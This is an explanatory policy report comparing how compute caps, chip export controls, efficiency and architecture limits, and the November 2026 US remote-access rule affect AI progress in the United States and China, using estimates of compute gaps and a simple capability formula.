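# How Compute Restrictions Affect AI Development in the United States and China

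## Compute, efficiency and the limits proposed on each

Developers of large AI models depend on computing power, or compute, and Chinese developers have much less than American ones. Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China to preserve this gap. Some proposals would limit how much compute developers in both countries can use, or restrict model designs that use compute more efficiently. People disagree about which country these limits would slow more.

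One view is that Chinese developers would lose more from limits on compute, because they are short of it. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, called compute "China's principal chokepoint in the AI race". The other view is that American developers would lose more from a ban on efficient designs, because a gain in efficiency is worth more to whoever has more compute to apply it to. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, supports part of this view by arguing that some innovations save more compute the larger the training run. Both views can be right because they concern different limits, so it matters whether a limit restricts chips or designs.

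### Compute and its three uses

The usual measures of compute are the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs (FLOP, for floating-point operations) and the number of chips that perform them. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip that is now a common yardstick, performs roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second at its peak. At that rate, training R1 on a single H100 would have taken more than sixty years, so developers run thousands of chips in parallel.

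AI developers use compute for experiments, final training runs and inference. In experiments, researchers test ideas, such as whether a training method that works on a small model still works on a larger one. A final training run produces the model the developer means to release by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference, or serving users, means running the finished model each time someone asks it a question. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also lists generating artificial training data and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. These fall partly under experiments and partly under training.

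AI companies spend more of their compute money on experiments than on final training runs or serving users combined, according to Epoch AI. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI likewise spend much more on experiments than on final runs. The compute used to train one famous model is therefore a poor guide to its developer's compute budget, which is all the compute the developer can use in a given period for experiments, final training runs and serving users. These three uses compete for the same chips. Compute also costs developers much more than anything else they pay for. OpenAI, for example, spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries, according to a press estimate cited by IAPS.

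### Efficiency and compute multipliers

Efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Better algorithms, better training data and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) all raise it. An innovation's compute multiplier is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for a given result, so with a 2x multiplier, a training run achieves what previously took twice as much compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by efficiency.

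If an American developer has 100 units of compute and a Chinese developer has 10, an innovation that doubles the effective compute of both raises the totals to 200 and 20. As Epoch AI observes, a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both sides benefit equally, but the difference grows from 90 units to 180. If the innovation is scale-dependent, meaning that it works better with more compute, it might triple the American developer's effective compute and only double the Chinese developer's. The totals would then be 300 and 20, and the ratio would rise from ten to fifteen.

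Public claims about algorithmic efficiency often include savings from other sources. DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, matched the performance of OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 at roughly a tenth of the training cost, but IAPS attributes the saving to better Nvidia chips as well as better algorithms, so the compute multiplier must have been smaller than 10x. IAPS also points out that developers respond to better algorithms by training larger models and serving more users, and that training has become more compute-intensive over the same decade in which algorithms became more efficient. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire puts the growth of the largest training runs at 4.2 times a year since 2018.

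### Efficient architectures

A model's architecture specifies how many layers of calculation it has, what each layer does with its inputs, and how information passes between the words of a text. Developers choose the architecture first, and training then sets the model's parameters. Most current language models are versions of the Transformer, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017.

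An efficient architecture reaches the same capability with less compute in training, in use or in both. Mixture-of-experts models divide many of their parameters into groups called "experts" and use only a few experts for each word. This reduces the number of operations per word, but the model still has to keep all its experts in memory. More efficient forms of attention, the step in which a model relates each word to the others in the text, compare fewer words or store less about each. Recurrent designs send intermediate results through the same layers several times, so that a model with fewer parameters can do more calculation. This saves memory but may well require extra operations.

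### The size of the gap

Published figures imply different compute gaps between the United States and China, from about 7:1 to more than 25:1, mostly because they count different things.

The gap is widest in chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, Epoch AI converts both totals into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak operations per second by those of an H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same method. Measured this way, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million. Huawei would therefore make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4% as much compute. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty, that share is at most 6%.

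Other estimates are similar. The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose figures Feith cites, expects the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips from Huawei in 2026 and 6.89 million from the United States, or a Huawei share of about 1% to 2%. McGuire had earlier projected a share under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027, using mid-range assumptions about Huawei's production.

H100-equivalents leave out factors such as memory, the links between chips, and software. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's real performance is probably lower than the count suggests, because its software is far less mature than Nvidia's. The omissions matter most for serving users, where memory speed often limits a chip's performance. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running collection of findings, reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute measured in operations per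 second grew only 2.6-fold.

Comparing Nvidia with Huawei is also an imperfect way to compare the United States with China. Nvidia sells worldwide, some of its chips end up in China, and American companies have other suppliers. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is more than twice what Huawei will make all year.

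Counts of where the chips have gone show a narrower gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the result of an analysis of customs records from October 2026: since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. If one counts by owner, the Chinese share is only half as large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and five American companies over 70%. Google alone had about a quarter, some 5 million H100-equivalents. (An older pair of national shares, 75% and 15%, which IAPS quotes, covers AI supercomputers only.)

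Smuggling may explain part of the gap between 5% and 10%. The 5% ownership figure excludes chips that reached China in breach of US rules. Epoch AI's median estimate for these chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world's total, 5% is about 1 million, and adding the median estimate of smuggled chips would raise China's share to roughly 8%.

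Rented compute is harder to assign to a country. A Chinese company can rent chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Virginia, which US export controls still allowed in June 2026, according to Feith. A count by location assigns those chips to Malaysia or the United States, and a count by owner assigns them to the company that leases them out. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate also leaves them out, because it includes only chips that physically entered China. Chinese developers have therefore been able to use more compute than any of these national figures shows.

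A country's total compute is not the same as what its best developers can use. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI developers. Spending by company is a closer measure. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Spending figures also include rented chips, which matters because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI.

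The gap in compute may differ from the gap in spending. If Huawei's best current chip costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, a dollar spent on Nvidia's B300 buys about 3.4 times as many operations per second, though no more memory bandwidth. A Chinese developer that had to rely on Huawei would then be further behind in compute than in spending. However, the gap may be smaller for China's biggest chip buyers, which are internet companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance rather than MiniMax and Zhipu AI. For companies of that type, McGuire puts the ratio of American to Chinese investment in AI data centres at seven to one in late 2025. Ten to one is a reasonable estimate of the gap between leading developers, but only a rough one.

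Final training runs also depend on how many chips a developer can bring together, since training is easiest with all of them in one place. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world.

The production figures also roughly indicate where the other ratios are heading. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continues, chips from the latest twelve months will make up around 60% of all the AI compute ever sold, and the world's stock of chips will soon resemble its recent output. If China could add only Huawei's chips, its share of the total would fall well below today's. Imports, smuggling, renting or faster growth in Chinese production could prevent that. So far the best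 Chinese models trail the American ones by months, which is less than one might expect from compute gaps of this size.

### Four kinds of limit

Proposals to restrict AI development differ in what they target (physical compute, efficiency or the finished model) and in whom they cover.

Some restrictions single out one country. The main example is the US export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. McGuire describes their goal as the largest possible American advantage, which the United States pursues by making it hard for China to gather enough chips for large-scale AI. Controls like these mostly limit physical compute, but a government can also target a country's efficiency. Anthropic, in a pair of scenarios for 2028, urges American policymakers to tighten limits on Chinese labs' access to compute and to disrupt their distillation of American models. Disrupting distillation would reduce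 the capability a Chinese developer gets from its chips without reducing the number of chips it has.

A compute cap limits how much compute a training run or a cluster of chips may use. A cap covering both the United States and China would set the same terms for each, but it could affect them differently because it constrains only those who would otherwise exceed it. A cap on the number of operations also loosens as efficiency improves, unless someone lowers it. After a 2x gain in efficiency, a run at the cap gives the result that previously required twice as much compute. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 capped compute in a different sense, by limiting chip exports to most countries, which makes it an export control. The Trump administration stopped enforcing it that May.

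Limits on architectures affect efficiency. An architecture limit is a rule or agreement not to build models with certain designs, regardless of how much compute they use. A limit on research would apply earlier, to the work that leads to such designs. The motive may have little to do with compute. For instance, a limit might cover some recurrent designs because they carry out more of a model's reasoning in a form that people cannot read. If a forbidden design is also efficient, everyone who complies must use more compute to reach the same capability. These limits are harder to enforce than limits on chips, because a design is an idea and can cross borders without a customs check.

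A limit on capability applies to the model itself. It might forbid developers to train or release any model that scores above a set level on agreed tests, however they built it. A more efficient design would let a developer reach that level sooner and more cheaply, but not exceed it. If both countries complied, the one behind could keep catching up until it reached the limit too. Capability is hard to measure, however. A limit would need a measure similar to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one. Yet developers can tune a model to do well on particular tests while it remains weaker in general, and a model could also be more capable than its scores indicate.

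## How to tell which country a limit slows more

Whether a limit has slowed China more than the United States can depend on the measure. Two years after a limit takes effect, for example, Chinese models might trail American ones by more months than before, but by no more points on capability tests. The capability gap is the difference between the two countries' best models at one moment, on some scale of capability. The lag is how much later one country's best models reach the same capability as the other's. If the United States reaches a level in May and China reaches it in December, the lag is seven months. The absolute pace is how fast a country's own models improve, regardless of the other country's progress, so a limit can halve both countries' pace without changing the capability gap.

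### A formula for capability

A simple formula shows how these measures relate. It is an illustration, not a published result, and it leaves out almost everything except compute and efficiency:

capability = a × ln(E × K)

K is a developer's compute budget and E is its efficiency, so E × K is its effective compute. The constant a only sets the size of a point on the capability scale. Because the formula uses the natural logarithm, ln, each doubling of effective compute adds about 0.69a to capability, whether the developer starts with ten units or a million.

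In the earlier example of a tenfold gap, K = 100 for an American developer and K = 10 for a Chinese one. If both have the same efficiency E, the capability gap is a × ln(100E) − a × ln(10E). E cancels out, leaving a × ln 10, or about 2.3a. An innovation that doubles efficiency for both developers adds 0.69a to each one's capability, and a ban on that innovation subtracts 0.69a from each, so neither changes the gap.

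Some data support the formula. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, to the model's training compute, release period and developer. Because scores cannot exceed 100%, the study converted them into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. A tenfold increase in training compute raised the log-odds by 0.79.

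Mertens and colleagues' regression assumes that better techniques multiply compute, as E does in the formula, so it cannot prove that they do. But if newer techniques had made extra compute more valuable, the figure of 0.79 should have risen over time, and they found no statistically significant change. Their sample leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and account for much of the progress since late 2024. Their compute figures for the largest proprietary models are outside estimates.

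### Why both arguments sound right

People who expect limits on compute to hurt China more than the United States often argue that an extra chip helps a developer more when it has fewer of them. The formula supports this for a single chip. One extra unit of compute adds roughly a/K (the derivative of the formula with respect to K), which is 0.1a for a developer with 10 units and 0.01a for a developer with 100. If each loses 5 units, the Chinese developer, which starts with 10, loses half its compute and 0.69a of capability, while the American developer, which starts with 100, loses 5% of its compute and 0.05a of capability.

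The result changes if the limit removes the same percentage of each developer's compute. When both lose half, each loses 0.69a and the gap stays at 2.3a. So the scarcity argument holds when both lose the same number of chips, but not when they lose the same share. Export controls widen the gap even without the scarcity argument. Halving only the Chinese developer's compute widens it from 2.3a to 3.0a because the US developer loses nothing.

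In the formula, doubling E adds 0.69a to both developers, which contradicts the opposing argument that efficient designs are worth more to whoever has more compute. That argument does hold for absolute gains if the value of AI to a developer grows as the square root of E × K. Starting from E = 1, doubling E then raises the American developer's value from 10 to 14.1, a gain of 4.1 units, and the Chinese developer's from 3.2 to 4.5, a gain of 1.3. A ban on the innovation would therefore deprive the American developer of about three times as much value, but the ratio between the two developers' values would stay at about 3.2 to 1.

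Time horizons, a measure of AI capability, can easily be converted from one scale to the other. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) reports that the longest horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Epoch AI suggests measuring capability by the logarithm of the time horizon, which might rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. On that scale, an efficiency gain shared by both countries leaves the gap between them unchanged, but measured in hours, the gap widens. If the best American model can manage 16-hour tasks and the best Chinese model 8-hour tasks, a shared innovation that doubles both horizons widens the gap from 8 hours to 16.

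Neither scale is right for every purpose. A company that sells AI services earns more when its models do more work, so absolute differences matter to its revenue. In a contest to reach a particular capability first, such as finding software flaws that nobody else can find, dates matter more. The lag is useful for such a contest because it compares the dates on which two countries reached the same level, and those dates are the same on either scale.

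### Gap, lag and pace

Converting the compute gap into a time lag requires knowing how fast effective compute grows. If compute grows 4x a year and efficiency 3x in both countries, effective compute grows 12x a year. A Chinese developer with a tenth of the American compute then lags by the time it takes effective compute to grow tenfold, which is ln 10 ÷ ln 12 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months.

Now suppose that a limit freezes efficiency in both countries. Effective compute then grows only 4x a year, so growing tenfold takes ln 10 ÷ ln 4 = 1.66 years, or about 20 months. The capability gap is still 2.3a, but the lag has nearly doubled because each country's pace has fallen by 44%, from 2.5a to 1.4a a year.

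On the day of the freeze, China would still be where the United States had been 11 months earlier. The lag would then lengthen gradually, reaching 20 months when China arrived at the level the United States had reached when the freeze began. An observer who saw the lag grow each month might conclude that the limit was hurting China more, even though both countries were losing the same amount of progress.

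The table compares several limits on these assumptions. The lags are the ones that each case eventually settles at.

| Case | Capability gap | Lag | Pace in each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.3a | 11 months | 2.5a a year |
| Efficiency frozen in both countries | 2.3a | 20 months | 1.4a a year |
| Compute frozen at current levels in both countries | 2.3a | 25 months | 1.1a a year |
| Compute halved once in both countries | 2.3a | 11 months | 2.5a a year after the cut |
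| Compute halved once in China only | 3.0a | 14 months | 2.5a a year after the cut |

Halving a developer's compute once sets it back by about 3.3 months (ln 2 ÷ ln 12 of a year). In the earlier example, losing 5 units would therefore set the Chinese developer back by 3.3 months and the American one by about a week.

Measured rates of progress also show how a gap in scores differs from a lag in time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The rate for non-reasoning models is 6 points a year. A 7-point gap is therefore a lag of six months at the faster rate and 14 months at the slower one.

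Scores can also mislead in the other direction, by making a gap look trivial. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7%, on Arena, which ranks models by people's choices between pairs of answers. The percentage means little, because the zero point of Arena's scale is arbitrary. On this type of scale, a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That sounds like a near tie, but the average Chinese lag of seven months that Epoch AI measures on its own index sounds substantial.

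The overall pace of AI development also matters, especially to anyone who wants to slow it. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that because extra compute brings diminishing returns, the rate of progress over time depends on how often efficiency doubles. A limit on efficiency could therefore slow both countries a great deal without changing which one is ahead or by how much.

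### How fast compute and efficiency grow

The assumption that compute grows 4x a year fits recent estimates for the leading American developers. K most closely matches a developer's total compute, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates for OpenAI. The company had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so its compute grew about 4x a year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown slightly faster, by 5x a year since 2020.

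Compute growth may slow because the leading developers have been taking a rising share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that they will use about 80% within five years if their compute keeps quadrupling each year while the world's triples. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the world's. If compute grew 3x a year in both countries, the lag in the formula would be about 13 months.

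Chinese compute may also grow more slowly than American compute. If it grew 3x a year while American compute grew 4x, the formula implies that the capability gap would widen by 0.29a and the lag by about 1.4 months every year. A control that reduces the growth rate of a country's compute therefore sets the country back further the longer it lasts, unlike a single cut in its stock of chips.

Estimates of efficiency growth vary far more. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3x to 60x a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2x to 6x. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) added up the effects of individual innovations between 2012 and 2023 and got about 2.1x a year. Tadepalli pools four estimates and gets about 2.5x, relying mainly on how fast the compute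 needed to run a model at a fixed test score has fallen. Mertens and colleagues find that progress common to all developers cut the training compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or 3x to 4x a year. An essay from Epoch AI gives a higher best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. That estimate includes improvements in post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant or reasoner.

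Some of this spread arises because the estimates measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes this objection even to three well-known estimates that nearly agree, at roughly 3x to 4x a year. The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. For each level of capability, it measures how fast the minimum training compute used to reach that level fell. Followers can lower this minimum with distillation. As Epoch AI notes, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level but does not let the developer of the strongest model go further with the same compute. The 60x figure is thus a better guide to how fast followers' compute needs fall than to E, which in the formula stretches the leader's compute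 as much as the follower's.

Using 3x a year for E is therefore cautious but defensible. It also means that efficiency accounts for 44% of the growth in capability in the formula (ln 3 ÷ ln 12), close to an independent estimate by Whitfill and colleagues that better software accounts for 46% of the growth in METR's time horizons. Tadepalli adopts that estimate but allows for anything from 31% to 71%.

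Other plausible rates change the lag by a few months. If efficiency grows 2x a year, the lag is 13 months. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates that effective compute grows 10x a year, which makes the lag 12 months. If efficiency alone grows 10x a year, the lag is 7.5 months, close to the measured average of seven. That match does not prove that efficiency grows so fast, since a smaller compute gap or an efficiency gain that only Chinese developers received would also shorten the lag. But the faster efficiency grows, the more a freeze lengthens the lag. If efficiency grows 10x a year, a freeze would lengthen the lag from 7.5 months to 20, and the capability gap would still be 2.3a.

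### Three departures from neutrality

An efficiency improvement that seems available to both countries affects them unequally if its benefits depend on scale, if extra capability stops being useful, or if one country has less access to the improvement than the other.

Scale-dependent efficiency gains favour the United States. If E grows as K^0.2, a developer with ten times the compute also gets about 1.6 times the efficiency. A tenfold gap in compute then acts like a gap of 10^1.2, or about 16x, and the capability gap rises from 2.3a to 2.8a. A ban on the innovations that produce these gains would return the gap to 2.3a, so the American developer would lose more. Scale-dependence changes the lag less, from 11 months to 12 if it adds to the assumed 3x growth in efficiency, or to 13 if the 3x already includes it. Gundlach and colleagues find large scale-dependent gains in the move to the Transformer,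 though their experiments used very little compute.

Because efficiency depends partly on scale, limiting compute also slows efficiency growth. If compute grows 4x a year and E rises as K^0.2, the added compute raises efficiency 1.3x a year. Freezing compute would then cut efficiency growth from 3x a year to about 2.3x, even if researchers kept finding new ideas at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues add that developers may miss scale-dependent innovations without large experiments, because the benefits look modest at small scale.

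A ceiling on useful capability favours China. For some work, such as translating routine documents, a better model adds little once existing models make almost no mistakes. Suppose usefulness stops rising at E × K = 100, where the American developer already stands. Doubling efficiency then adds nothing to the American developer's useful capability but adds 0.69a to the Chinese developer's, which shrinks the gap from 2.3a to 1.6a. A ban on the innovation behind this doubling would slow only China. The effect depends on the type of work, since scientific research may not have the same ceiling as translation.

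A model can keep getting more useful after its test score nears the maximum. With the slope Mertens and colleagues found, ten times the compute raises a score from 50% to 69%, but only from 90% to 95%. The second gain looks small mainly because the test has too few hard questions. Converting scores to log-odds, as they did, corrects for this, but their results still show a hint of diminishing returns. Among major developers' models, ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 1.10 in the half with less training compute and by only 0.47 in the half with more. If that pattern were general, a given efficiency gain would be more useful to the developer with less compute. This is weak evidence, because each half has only 61 models and the compute figures for the largest models are uncertain.

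If only the American developer doubles its efficiency, the gap widens as much as if the Chinese developer had lost half its compute, and the lag grows to 14 months. If only the Chinese developer becomes more efficient, for example by 3x through distillation, the gap falls to 1.2a and the lag to about 6 months. Developers do differ in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used training compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and that Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently as they did. Their estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are too imprecise to show whether either was ahead of DeepSeek.

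AI's help with research could come to benefit only the United States. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI helping researchers and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Both figures are very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3x or 3x.

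AI models that do research need compute to run, which gives the developer with more chips an advantage. Tadepalli describes AI research as a set of tasks divided between people and copies of an AI model. When efficiency rises, the same chips can do more of this work, much as if there were more researchers. A developer with ten times the chips could run ten times as many copies, but it would make less than ten times the progress because copies working in parallel would duplicate some of each other's work. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, efficiency gains speed up further research enough that progress keeps accelerating without any extra chips. The constant growth rates in the formula would then no longer hold, and a constant lag in months would mean an ever larger gap in capability.

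These departures can also offset one another. With a tenfold compute gap, a scale effect of K^0.2 gives the American developer an extra gain of 1.6x. If distillation gave the Chinese developer alone a gain of 1.6x, the capability gap would return to 2.3a. A limit that removed only one of these gains would shift the gap by about 0.46a, or roughly two months of progress at the assumed rates, but removing both would leave it unchanged.

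## The argument that chip controls bind Chinese developers

A limit that takes compute from China alone widens the capability gap, and the United States designed its export controls to be such a limit. Whether they slow Chinese developers depends on four premises:

1. The most capable models need very large amounts of compute.
2. The controls reduce the compute that Chinese developers can get.
3. Chinese developers cannot replace it at a similar price.
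4. Nothing else, such as money, talent, electricity or Beijing's own policy, would hold them back first.

If all four are true, chips are the binding constraint on Chinese developers, meaning the input whose shortage limits their pace. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes this argument at length. It grants that Chinese labs have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but says they have too few chips to compete. Anthropic competes with these labs and wants tighter controls, so its claims need independent support.

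### The need for compute

Anthropic attributes most past gains in AI capability to greater use of compute. The estimates in the previous section narrowly support this claim, with compute accounting for a little over half of progress. American developers also keep making their largest training runs four or five times bigger each year, which they would be unlikely to pay for if smaller runs worked as well.

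Chinese developers also say they need more compute. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, including in its December 2025 technical paper on the V3.2 model. Anthropic quotes an unnamed executive at a large Chinese cloud company who described the effect of supplying restricted US chips to China as "huge, really huge".

A developer that is content to follow the leaders needs much less compute, because the amount required for a given level of capability falls every year. A chip shortage therefore affects how closely it can follow more than what it can eventually build.

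### From the A100 ban to the H200 licences

In October 2022, the United States banned exports to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, published further rules on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. In December 2024 the government added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to the controls. The controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy and, by restricting equipment and memory, the chips that Chinese factories can produce.

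Nvidia kept selling weaker chips in China, the best of which was the H20, a degraded version of its H200. On 8 December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200 itself. By McGuire's figures, the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power. He calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than its own factories could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029.

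In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) attached conditions, including a cap on a product's total shipments to China and Macau at half of its shipments to American customers. That allowance stops growing once American customers switch to newer chips. In November 2026, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200s to China, although it held some US licences to do so.

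It is hard to estimate how much compute China has lost to the controls. Before them, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. Since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI compute has ended up there, including Chinese-made chips. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that China might have had about twice as much compute without the controls. Under the formula from the previous section, halving a country's compute sets it back 3.3 months.

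Chinese companies could also rent the chips they could not buy. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August 2026 a US agency was mapping these rentals, prompted by the Chinese model Kimi K3.

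### How the November 2026 rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for some shipments of advanced AI chips to overseas data centres. A seller needs one if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence. The government made the rule public on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later.

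The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. At peak speed, that many chips could repeat the training of DeepSeek's R1 in about a month, but real runs are slower, and the leading developers now train much larger models.

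The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network. Chinese developers can apparently still rent smaller blocks of chips at unconnected sites. These would be of little use for a large training run but could serve users or run small experiments. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, thinks Chinese labs may respond by training at home and running inference abroad, according to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

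Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". This threat matters more to an operator that wants new Nvidia chips than to one that already has all it needs. BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule could be nearly a ban or fairly mild.

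The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos for a social media feed. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, could use this exemption to keep some computing capacity abroad, and officials may struggle to verify that it never trains language models on the same chips.

To address smuggling, the rule now also requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final user is, unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the seller files reports. The rule will also make it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made in foreign factories.

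### Gaps in the rule and smuggling

Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that American data centres supply about 13% of China's remote access to chips. ByteDance accounts for most of this, renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips (range 10,000 to 200,000). Some of those chips may serve TikTok's American business rather than a Chinese AI lab.

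This route may have stayed small because Chinese companies worry about American surveillance. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, thinks they prefer third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. Now that third countries are harder to use, some companies may accept that risk.

Smuggling is a larger gap. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, based on SemiAnalysis data that tracks where AI chips are made and where they go. That figure excludes the weaker chips Nvidia designed to comply with US rules. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, or roughly twice that with its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power one to two million H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000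 is lower, but it only runs through the end of 2025.

Smugglers use several routes. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace restricted chips. She found purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. US authorities also suspect Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, of diverting at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and on 23 November added it to a list of foreign companies subject to export restrictions. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center for Technology and Statecraft's report, told Rogelberg that smugglers will probably move to Japan, Taiwan and Europe as Southeast Asia becomes harder to use.

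Smuggling and renting mean that the controls have removed less compute than their text suggests, but they also indicate that Chinese companies are short of chips. A company that could buy enough chips openly would have little reason to deal with smugglers, who may suddenly lose their supply. If smuggling and renting filled the whole shortage, the controls would not bind, but the reaction to the November rule suggests that they were far from filling it.

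### First effects

Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supplied about 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese firms before the rule (interviewed in Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). The Institute for Progress had projected that the compute Chinese firms could rent abroad would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That increase of 1.8 million is about twice what Huawei will make in 2026, so the rule threatens China's largest expected source of new compute as well as chips already in use.

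The companies have mostly described effects they expect. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for the next versions of Tencent's models (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Alibaba said a day later that the rule could affect some of its data centre plans abroad and that it was still assessing the consequences. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term target for data centre expansion, according to Kok and colleagues. Neither company announced that it had postponed a model.

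Immediately after the rule, banks paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to Southeast Asia. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since then, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of these deals may resume if BIS grants licences.

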